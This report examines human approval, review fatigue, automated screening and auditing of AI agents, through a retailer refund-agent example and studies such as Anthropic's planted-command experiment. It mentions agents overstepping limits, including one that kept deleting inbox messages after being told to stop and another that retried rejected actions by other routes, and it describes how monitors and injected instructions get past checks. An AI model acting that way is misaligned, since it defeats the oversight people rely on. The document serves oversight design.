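IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint for human approval. The first two are high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or paying. The others are atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set for themselves. Taken literally, the checkpoint for irreversible actions would require a person to approve every refund and e-mail, about 4,000 a day. IMDA also warns that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale, so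 the retailer has to treat these checkpoints as candidates and set limits on when each one applies.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers for security teams at financial companies. Each tier specifies what the agent needs in order to proceed:

| Tier | Actions | What the agent needs |
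|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work such as lookups, sorting alerts and summaries | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators, and actions that depend on confidence | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse or legally binding actions, and those that affect customers | A named person's explicit approval and a recorded justification |

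In one worked example, an agent examines an e-mail that appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both actions are reversible, so the case goes to Tier 2 and waits for an analyst to review it.

The example also shows how much the review decision depends on the labels. If the request is genuine, holding €184,000 affects a customer, which would put the action in Tier 3. The agent itself assigns the tier, just after reading an e-mail that an attacker may have written. AWS warns against this arrangement. Fatouros and colleagues have published a test plan but no results.

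The tiers are more useful than Singapore's levels for writing software, because they specify what form approval takes as well as whether it is needed. But they set no minimum amount, so even an $8 refund, which affects a customer and is hard to reverse, would need a named approval and a written justification. Singapore's third level handles small payments better.

### When a review is worth its cost

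To set such a limit, the retailer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. A review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, employees catch 70% of the wrong ones, and a three-minute review costs $2. Review is then worth its cost when a wrong refund would lose the retailer more than $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $143. If employees catch only 20%, that threshold rises to $500. For a $450 refund that the retailer couldn't recover if it were wrong, review prevents an expected loss of $6.30 at the 70% catch rate but only $1.80 at the 20% rate, which is less than the review costs.

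The retailer's $400 limit makes sense if employees catch about 25% of mistakes. If they catch 70%, the limit is too high, and the retailer loses money by not reviewing refunds between $143 and $400.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a similar rule for agents. In their model, an agent minimises cost by asking a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 99.6% for a $450 refund and a $2 review. This is equivalent to p × L > c, the formula above with a reviewer who catches every mistake. They also prove that any consistent bias in the agent's estimate of its accuracy raises the expected cost.

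A fuller calculation would include the harm that review can do. If employees wrongly reject 3% of correct refunds, and each rejection costs $30 in complaints and lost business, this adds about $0.88 to the cost of each review and raises the limit from $143 to about $206. The calculation should also account for workload, because *d* may fall as the queue grows.

The other triggers can improve on an amount limit by finding cases with a higher chance of error. If 10% of refunds are wrong when the agent's five plans disagree, reviewing those cases is worthwhile for refunds above about $29. If the cases a trigger selects are neither more likely to be wrong nor more costly than average, the trigger only adds work.

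### Legal duties and harm that money can't repair

The cost rule gives poor guidance on the credit restriction because most of the harm from a wrong restriction falls on the customer, and the retailer's accounts don't include that loss. Suppose a wrong restriction costs the retailer $60 in lost sales. Review would save an expected $0.84 and cost $2, so the retailer would skip it.

Legal duties exist partly for this reason, and they apply whether or not complying benefits the company. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's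 *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed, so the fine isn't final.

The retailer's process is similar because suspected fraud leads to a restriction with no person involved, although losing pay-later credit is less serious than losing one's income. If the law requires a person to decide, a low catch rate is a reason to improve the review rather than drop it.

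The rule also doesn't work for harm that nobody can repair, such as a leak of every customer's address. The retailer would have to guess *L*, and it can't estimate *p* well for something that has never gone wrong. After 300 exports without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The retailer should always require approval for such actions or, better, remove the agent's permission to carry them out.

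### What makes human involvement meaningful

An employee who clicks "approve" doesn't necessarily satisfy the law. In its draft guidance, the UK regulator sets out criteria for meaningful human involvement, and the credit restriction shows what they would require:

- **Timing.** The person must consider the case before the decision applies to the customer and while they can still change it. An employee who reads the file the next morning is too late.
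- **Authority.** The person needs the discretion and the power to change the outcome. Employee 17 in the complaints team can approve a refund but may have no say over credit, so the case should go to someone in the consumer credit team.
- **Competence.** The person needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, including what a fraud score can't establish.
- **Relevant data.** The person must take into account the information behind the decision. The score alone isn't enough if the agent also relied on the customer's order history.
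- **Every decision.** The person must meet these criteria each time. If an employee checks two of the day's 40 restrictions, the other 38 have no meaningful human involvement.

The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. A manager reviews the data and then decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement, even though software collected all the evidence.

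A fraud score is harder to review than a list of late arrivals. According to the draft, profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. An employee who sees only "0.81" has little basis for judging it, so the retailer should get the main factors behind each score from the fraud service. Without these factors, the retailer will find it hard to argue that its employee understood the system's logic.

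UK law permits most automated decisions with safeguards, so the retailer can either have a person properly review each restriction before it takes effect or automate the decision openly. A token review is the worst option because it costs money and the decision still counts as automated in law.

### How an approval should work

A reviewer needs more than the proposed action, but not the full log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says each request should identify the owner of the decision, the outcome at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why software can't decide, what is on hold, and what will restart it. For the refund run, the request could state that a customer reports a missing parcel, that nobody has checked the courier's tracking data, and that an employee must decide because $450 exceeds the limit. It would list the options as a refund, a replacement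 or a query to the courier, and show that both the payment and the credit restriction are on hold.

The same paper recommends that reviewers give their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so the retailer might require this step only for credit restrictions. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score to the request, but an uncalibrated score could mislead the employee. Showing the measured error rate for similar cases would be safer.

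Tencent, one of the companies in Singapore's framework, has its coding agent explain complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, the agent describes the file the command will create and adds that the original data won't change. This helps people who can't read the command. But if the model writes the explanation, it can repeat its own mistake in it, so the approval request should also show the exact amount, order and recipient from the tool call.

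AWS advises companies to save the full evidence before notifying the reviewer, and to let the reviewer open it in the same place where they approve or deny. The retailer can then record whether employees open it.

The agent also needs a rule for when no reviewer answers. AWS describes a timeout that passes the request to a second reviewer or a manager, and usually blocks the action if they don't respond either. IMDA also recommends refusal as the default when reviewers are unreachable. For the credit restriction, this means the customer keeps their credit. For the refund, a final refusal would be unfair because the retailer's lack of staff isn't the customer's fault, so the refund should stay on hold while someone else takes over the request. The harness has to save the run's state during the wait. In one AWS service, a session that stops responding during the wait ends after 15 minutes.

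An approval can cover one action or a class of actions. Tencent's agent keeps permission to edit files only for the current session, but permission for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. The agent can require approval again if a later command fits an approved pattern but looks suspicious, such as by writing an unexpected file. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, resource or set of parameters and the company can audit and revoke it. AWS advises against approving every future operation of one type.

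If a courier's van burns, for instance, the retailer could give a standing approval, valid until Friday, for refunds of up to $450 for the parcels on that van. It shouldn't give a standing approval for credit restrictions, because then nobody would consider each customer individually.

An approval must lapse if the action changes. The harness can store a fingerprint of the exact request and compare it with the payment just before it goes out. If the agent has changed the amount, the order or the recipient, the fingerprints won't match and the employee has to review the payment again. The facts behind an approval can also change. If the courier finds the parcel after the approval, the payment is the same but there is no longer a reason to make it. The retailer should therefore list the facts that an approval depends on, such as the parcel's status and the fraud score, and check them again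 before paying.

### Approval before or sampling afterwards

Having a person approve an action before the agent takes it can prevent a mistake, but every customer in the queue has to wait. Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards delays nobody and costs much less. It can't prevent the mistakes it finds, so it suits actions that are cheap or easy to correct.

Sampling also provides the error rate used in the cost rule. Suppose employees check a random 2% of the 1,900 daily refunds below the limit, which is 38 a day or 760 in 20 days. If they find 11 wrong refunds and usually catch 70% of mistakes, the true error rate is about 2%, give or take roughly one percentage point. Reviewing only large or suspicious refunds can't provide this figure, because those cases aren't typical.

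A small random sample will miss most rare faults, such as an occasional refund to the wrong card. An automatic comparison of card numbers would find those refunds at once.

As a middle course, the agent can schedule an action for the next day and let an employee cancel it before then. This works for small refunds that look slightly odd. It doesn't satisfy the UK criteria when the action is a credit restriction, because the restriction would take effect even if nobody had considered it.

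### Triggers for the refund agent

| Trigger | Who reviews, and when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above $400 | A complaints employee, before payment | Pass it to a second employee after 30 minutes and keep the refund on hold |
| Refunds to one customer above $400 in 30 days | A complaints employee, before payment | The same |
| Any credit restriction | A consumer credit employee, before it takes effect | Leave the credit unchanged |
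| An e-mail to an address that isn't on the account, or with an amount that differs from the refund | A complaints employee, before it goes out | Don't send it |
| An action with no class on the decision map | The owner of the tool, before it runs | Refuse it |
| Five versions of the plan that disagree about the outcome | A complaints employee, before any action | Keep the case on hold |
| A refusal that the customer disputes | An employee who can reverse it, afterwards | Pass it to a manager |
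| All other refunds | A complaints employee checks a random 2% afterwards | Check them the next day |

Before switching on these triggers, the retailer should estimate how many reviews they will create, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. At 10,000 tool calls a day, a trigger that wrongly flags 1% of them adds 100 reviews. Suppose the daily cases are 100 large refunds, 40 restrictions, 30 running totals, 30 of the other kinds and the sample of 38. That makes 238 reviews, or about 12 hours of work.

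*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. On a busy day, the retailer can postpone the sample and let large refunds wait a little longer, but it shouldn't clear the queue by letting credit restrictions through without review.

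The $400 limit is the easiest trigger to adjust later, since the sample will show how often small refunds are wrong. If the error rate is 4% and employees catch 70% of mistakes, reviewing refunds above about $71 saves more than it costs. The retailer would then have to decide whether to hire more reviewers or improve the agent.

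## Do human reviewers catch bad decisions?

A review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes, and most of the retailer's calculations assume a catch rate of 70%. In controlled studies from 2026, people caught 14% to 76% of bad actions, depending on who they were, what they saw and how often something was wrong. Figures on how often users approve agents' requests are a much weaker guide to how many mistakes users catch.

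### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can count how users answer the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published a few months later, puts the figure at 97%.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. About half the users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules permit almost anything. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in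 about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Time pressure or fatigue can lead users to stop checking an agent's work even when they don't trust it more. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that software practitioners gave up on reviewing for these reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Because people file such reports when something goes wrong, the numbers don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

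### What happened when researchers planted mistakes

In the largest experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the sample is large, and the command should have been fairly easy to recognise as dangerous.

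Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found much higher catch rates. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
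| The same, with the exact details of the tool call | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People without a software background did about as well as the middle of this range. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. They may have allowed some of the rest on purpose. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome.

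Reviewing finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a hidden defect but still passed the visible checks. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

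These results affect which refunds are worth reviewing under the retailer's cost rule. With a catch rate of 76%, reviewing a refund pays for itself above about $132. At 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $735, so reviewing the $450 refund would lose money.

### Why people miss mistakes

Researchers knew long before AI agents that people are poor at supervising reliable machines. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but takes away the practice they need to step in. Later studies described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Computer security researchers similarly found that people often accept permission screens and consent dialogs because they look familiar.

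According to the newer work, even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem that only the agent's earlier steps reveal. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks for permission to send report.csv to an auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the file contains raw invoice data, and the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals.

A full log contains the missing evidence, but the reviewer has to piece it together. In the longest cases, which had 12 steps, participants who saw a log approved 20 of 60 bad requests, while those who saw the consequence approved 13 of 60. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a one-sentence summary may be too short for the most complicated cases.

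People also stop expecting mistakes when the agent is usually right. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The groups were small and the tasks differed, but the gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty.

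The experiments may therefore overstate how many bad decisions reviewers catch at work. In the study with the highest catch rate, half the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers, who did worst, saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. The people and tasks also differed, so rarity may not be the only reason for the difference in catch rates. But if 2% of the refund agent's payments are wrong, its reviewers are closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

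Reviewers often rely on weak evidence of success. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Reviewers can also prevent harm without understanding the problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people oversee agents that use websites designed to manipulate users. Oversight helped mainly because people stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, often without identifying the manipulation. This is reasonable when shopping online, but an employee who stopped every unusual refund would delay many legitimate ones.

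### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate has two possible explanations: reviewers have stopped looking, or the agent is nearly always right. Anthropic's figure of 97% is compatible with both. If 3% of the requests were bad and users caught all of them, users would approve 97%. They would also approve 97% if 20% of the requests were bad and they caught only 15% of those. (Both calculations assume that nobody rejects a good request.)

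Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks many users approve prompts without reading them. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they read some requests. But a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The planted commands are better evidence of inattention, at least among the testers.

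The two explanations can also be true together, since a reliable agent gives people a reason to stop looking. The retailer therefore needs to measure its reviewers' attention separately from the agent's error rate:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | It covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant |
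| Time per review | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case | A slow reviewer may be doing something else |
| Overrides, meaning rejections and edits | Whether reviewers ever change the outcome | A very reliable agent leaves little to change |
| A second, careful review of a sample | Mistakes that the first reviewer approved | Both reviewers may miss the same thing |
| Later reversals | Approved decisions that turned out to be wrong | Customers dispute wrong restrictions but seldom report refunds they shouldn't have received |

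*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of these measures for banks and similar companies. It warns that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. Singapore's framework for agents also recommends tracking overrides and response times. Both are easy to collect, but a low override rate could mean either that the agent makes good decisions or that reviewers miss the bad ones.

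Response times are somewhat more informative. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor way to measure attention. Very short times are a clear warning. If an employee approves 40 refunds in ten minutes and each file takes three minutes to read, they can't have read them all.

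The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch bad decisions is to plant some. The retailer could add two invented cases with mistakes to the 140 cases that employees already review each day, and have the software block the invented ones before they take effect. If employees caught 28 of the 40 mistakes planted over 20 days, their catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Planting many more each day would give a quicker answer but might make employees more alert than usual.

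The retailer should also check what the agent does after a rejection. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept trying to do the same thing another way. A log that recorded only rejections would make this reviewer look effective.

### Do fewer requests, better summaries or a second model help?

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could run commands without approval inside a sandbox (an isolated workspace). This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

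Asking people to review fewer actions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than participants who had to decide on all 18 actions.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average but blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task (39.6%). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the actions beyond the task that the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the result suggests that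 a retailer can't count on an "ask" rule to protect it without testing how people answer.

Better summaries seem more promising, though the evidence is thin. In Hossain and colleagues' study, most of the improvement came from showing people more facts: the exact details of the tool call, the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. Arranging these facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more.

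A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested one on 12 people, and their accuracy barely changed (77.1%, up from 72.9%). But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

The largest gains came from having a second model screen the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter checks each potentially risky action, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews the ones it flags. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

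Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment (89%). The testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 943. An earlier version did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, according to Anthropic's description of the system. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the refund agent's 10,000 daily tool calls would produce 40 wrong blocks a day.

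Screening doesn't always require a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a program that tracks which data went into each file and compares the agent's next action with the user's instructions. With one agent, it reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. But when the program's records were incomplete and it blocked every uncertain action, the agent completed only 77% of the harmless tasks.

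These systems mainly check whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the user's instructions. The retailer could use one to stop a refund to the wrong card. It would be less useful for judging whether a parcel really went missing, or whether a customer deserves to lose their credit. A screen that ignores tool results, as Anthropic's does, wouldn't use the courier's data or the fraud score.

### Should people still approve every action?

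Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks people mainly need to be able to see what the agent is doing and step in when necessary. Under this approach, the refund agent would work within fixed limits while employees monitored it and interrupted it when something looked wrong.

The poor catch rates support this argument, as does some evidence from real use. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is fairly weak because it covers only flagged sessions, users chose their own mode and a model judged the harm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite another comparison, of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer.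 The oversight method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected those actions, which suggests that limits on the agent may help more than closer review.

Monitoring depends on a person noticing a problem in time, and people often miss problems that have no visible sign. A refund takes only a few seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt it. Even when someone notices a problem, the agent may not stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. An interruption is reliable only if code outside the model enforces it.

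The opposing view is that some decisions need a person even if software makes fewer mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents' errors can be costly or irreversible, that companies can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that checking the results afterwards misses many errors. These are good reasons to check actions during the run, but they don't show that a person is the best choice to check them.

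A better reason for human review is that the right answer can depend on the person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that users' ideas of a correct result were partly subjective and changed as the agent worked, so the researchers expect user review to remain important even as models improve. For a decision such as the credit restriction, the law may also require review by someone with the authority to change the outcome, and the customer can reasonably want someone to consider their side.

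The two positions overlap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some users already limit approval to the steps they care about most. One person quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) kept a single rule for what an agent sent out: "nothing sends without a human".

Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of approval. The evidence favours software for catching dangerous commands. When approval is meant to make someone responsible for a decision, a low catch rate doesn't make the person unnecessary, but someone who approves without reading isn't really taking responsibility. If the retailer's employees miss most of the planted mistakes, its response should therefore depend on the type of decision. It can rely more on spending limits and automatic checks for refunds, but for credit restrictions that need a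 person, it should give reviewers fewer cases, more time and a fuller file. It should then test those reviewers again.

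## Can an auditor reconstruct a decision afterwards?

Suppose the customer complains three months later that the retailer refunded them for a parcel that never arrived and then cut off their pay-later credit. The auditor has three separate tasks. The first is to replay the run, which means establishing what the agent read and did, and in what order. The second, if something went wrong, is to find the step that caused it. The third is to judge whether the restriction was justified by what the retailer knew, or should have checked, at the time.

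An auditor can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Even if the log shows every step of the run, the auditor may not be able to tell which one went wrong. An auditor who finds the mistake still has to decide whether a careful employee would have restricted the credit if the mistake hadn't been made.

### Replaying the run

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that trade shares and proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone. The reviewer needs the time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete studies in the survey record three of these five items. Most of the systems are research prototypes, so a bank's own system may record more.

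Shah and Kathrotia's point about missing approvals and timestamps comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed runs from three collections that researchers use to test agents' security. One rule allows an agent to delete something only if someone approved the deletion earlier in the run. But approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, six of the 483 from STAC and two of the 571 records from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of the steps, but none had real timestamps.

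Without approvals, the rule amounts to "flag every deletion", and a list of keywords would have worked as well. In AgentDojo's banking runs, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks move money too. A payment rule did better when it could use earlier data to flag only payments to people missing from the account's records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of only 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

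These collections aren't company logs, and they lack approvals because of how they were set up. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn, so nobody can approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which the agent must get confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission before the change, but it was in the text of the conversation, so an auditor would have to search for it. The retailer avoids this problem by giving approvals their own field.

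The auditor should also check whether the log is complete. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests dividing the number of required entries found by the number that should exist. Suppose each credit restriction requires four entries (score, plan, approval and result), and the account system shows 40 restrictions on the day. The log should then contain 160 entries. If two restrictions are missing from the log entirely, the auditor finds 152 entries, or 95%. An auditor who counted restrictions in the agent's own log would find only 38, expect 152 entries and conclude that the log was 100% complete. The expected number therefore has to come from a system that the agent doesn't write to.

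Replaying can also mean running the agent again on the stored inputs. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Khatchadourian (2026) that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Frontier models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs, but were only 20% to 42% accurate. If the refund agent doesn't change the customer's credit in a rerun, the difference could be due to chance, a model update or an input missing from the log. To establish what happened, the auditor should step through the stored model outputs instead of running the model again. New runs are useful for testing a suspected cause.

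### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers call this task failure attribution. They usually look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. All the agents used GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

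The 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark tested three methods. One gives a model the whole log at once, another shows it one step at a time, and the third repeatedly halves the log to narrow the search. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

Newer models and methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three methods with 2026 models and compared them with a new one. The new method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The new method correctly identified step 16. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*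 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked five commercial models from 2026 to find the faulty step.

| Test | Method | Exact step found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of the three early methods, 2025 | 14.2% | Shah and Kathrotia |
| Who&When | Best of the same three, with 2026 models | 31.5–37.5% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When | DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
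| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | Asking a 2026 model | 42.9–52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | Asking a 2026 model | 25.0–39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Best of the three early methods, with 2026 models | 68.3–71.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 76.3–80.3% | Deng and colleagues |

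The percentages for short and long runs suggest test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so small differences between models on these sets mean little. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a larger successor with 12,000 failed runs. Its creators planted the errors, which may make them easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

Some of the weakness may lie in how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the logs. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself found it in only 14.3% with the best prompt. An auditor can't easily use this technique on a commercial model, because its internal activity isn't accessible.

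A model with a perfect score on these benchmarks might still be unable to investigate the customer's complaint. Who&When contains only failed runs, whereas the complaint might be unfounded. The benchmark also supplies the right answer to each task, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that investigators often lack it. There may also be no single responsible step. If the agent wrote a misleading summary and then relied too heavily on the fraud score, correcting either mistake might have saved the customer's credit.

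Such tools are still useful for narrowing a search. On Who&When, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one in about 70% of runs, which gives an auditor a good place to start in a log of 29 steps.

### What better records add

An auditor can't find a faulty step from a log that omits the evidence. The full results of Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults show how much this matters. They produced 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless, although they included approved sensitive actions, shortened conversations and ordinary rollbacks. Each of the other 120 contained one of six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs of each:

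- an outside text with hidden instructions and a false source label
- a summary that dropped a user's constraint
- a saved memory that lost its source
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old calculations on the model's server
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They then compared what different records revealed:

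| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring data (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The log of tool calls missed untrusted content that passed through memory, approvals that the agent reused and calculations left on the server. The standard monitoring data had no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate sensitive actions looked unauthorised and caused many false alarms. Code alone missed only constraints that were lost through paraphrasing in a summary.

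Removing the links between each record's inputs and outputs caused the largest drop in the share of faulty steps found, from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share fell to 65.0% without the records of approvals and server state, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a summary. If the retailer can make only one addition to an ordinary log, these results suggest that links from each decision to the material behind it would help most.

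The test is weaker evidence about real failures than its percentages suggest, because the planted faults suit the design of the records. None of the six involves an agent that has all the right information and judges it badly, for example by giving a fraud score too much weight. The system also hasn't been tested broadly on live work.

Once an auditor has found the faulty step, they can follow the same links to other decisions it affected. In an invented case from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a forged headline, "NVDA upgraded", and saves the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on two later days, and a loss on Day 9 prompts a review. The auditor can trace the purchases back to the headline, then trace the saved belief forward to both purchases. The links also show that a bond trade in between was unrelated and needs no correction.

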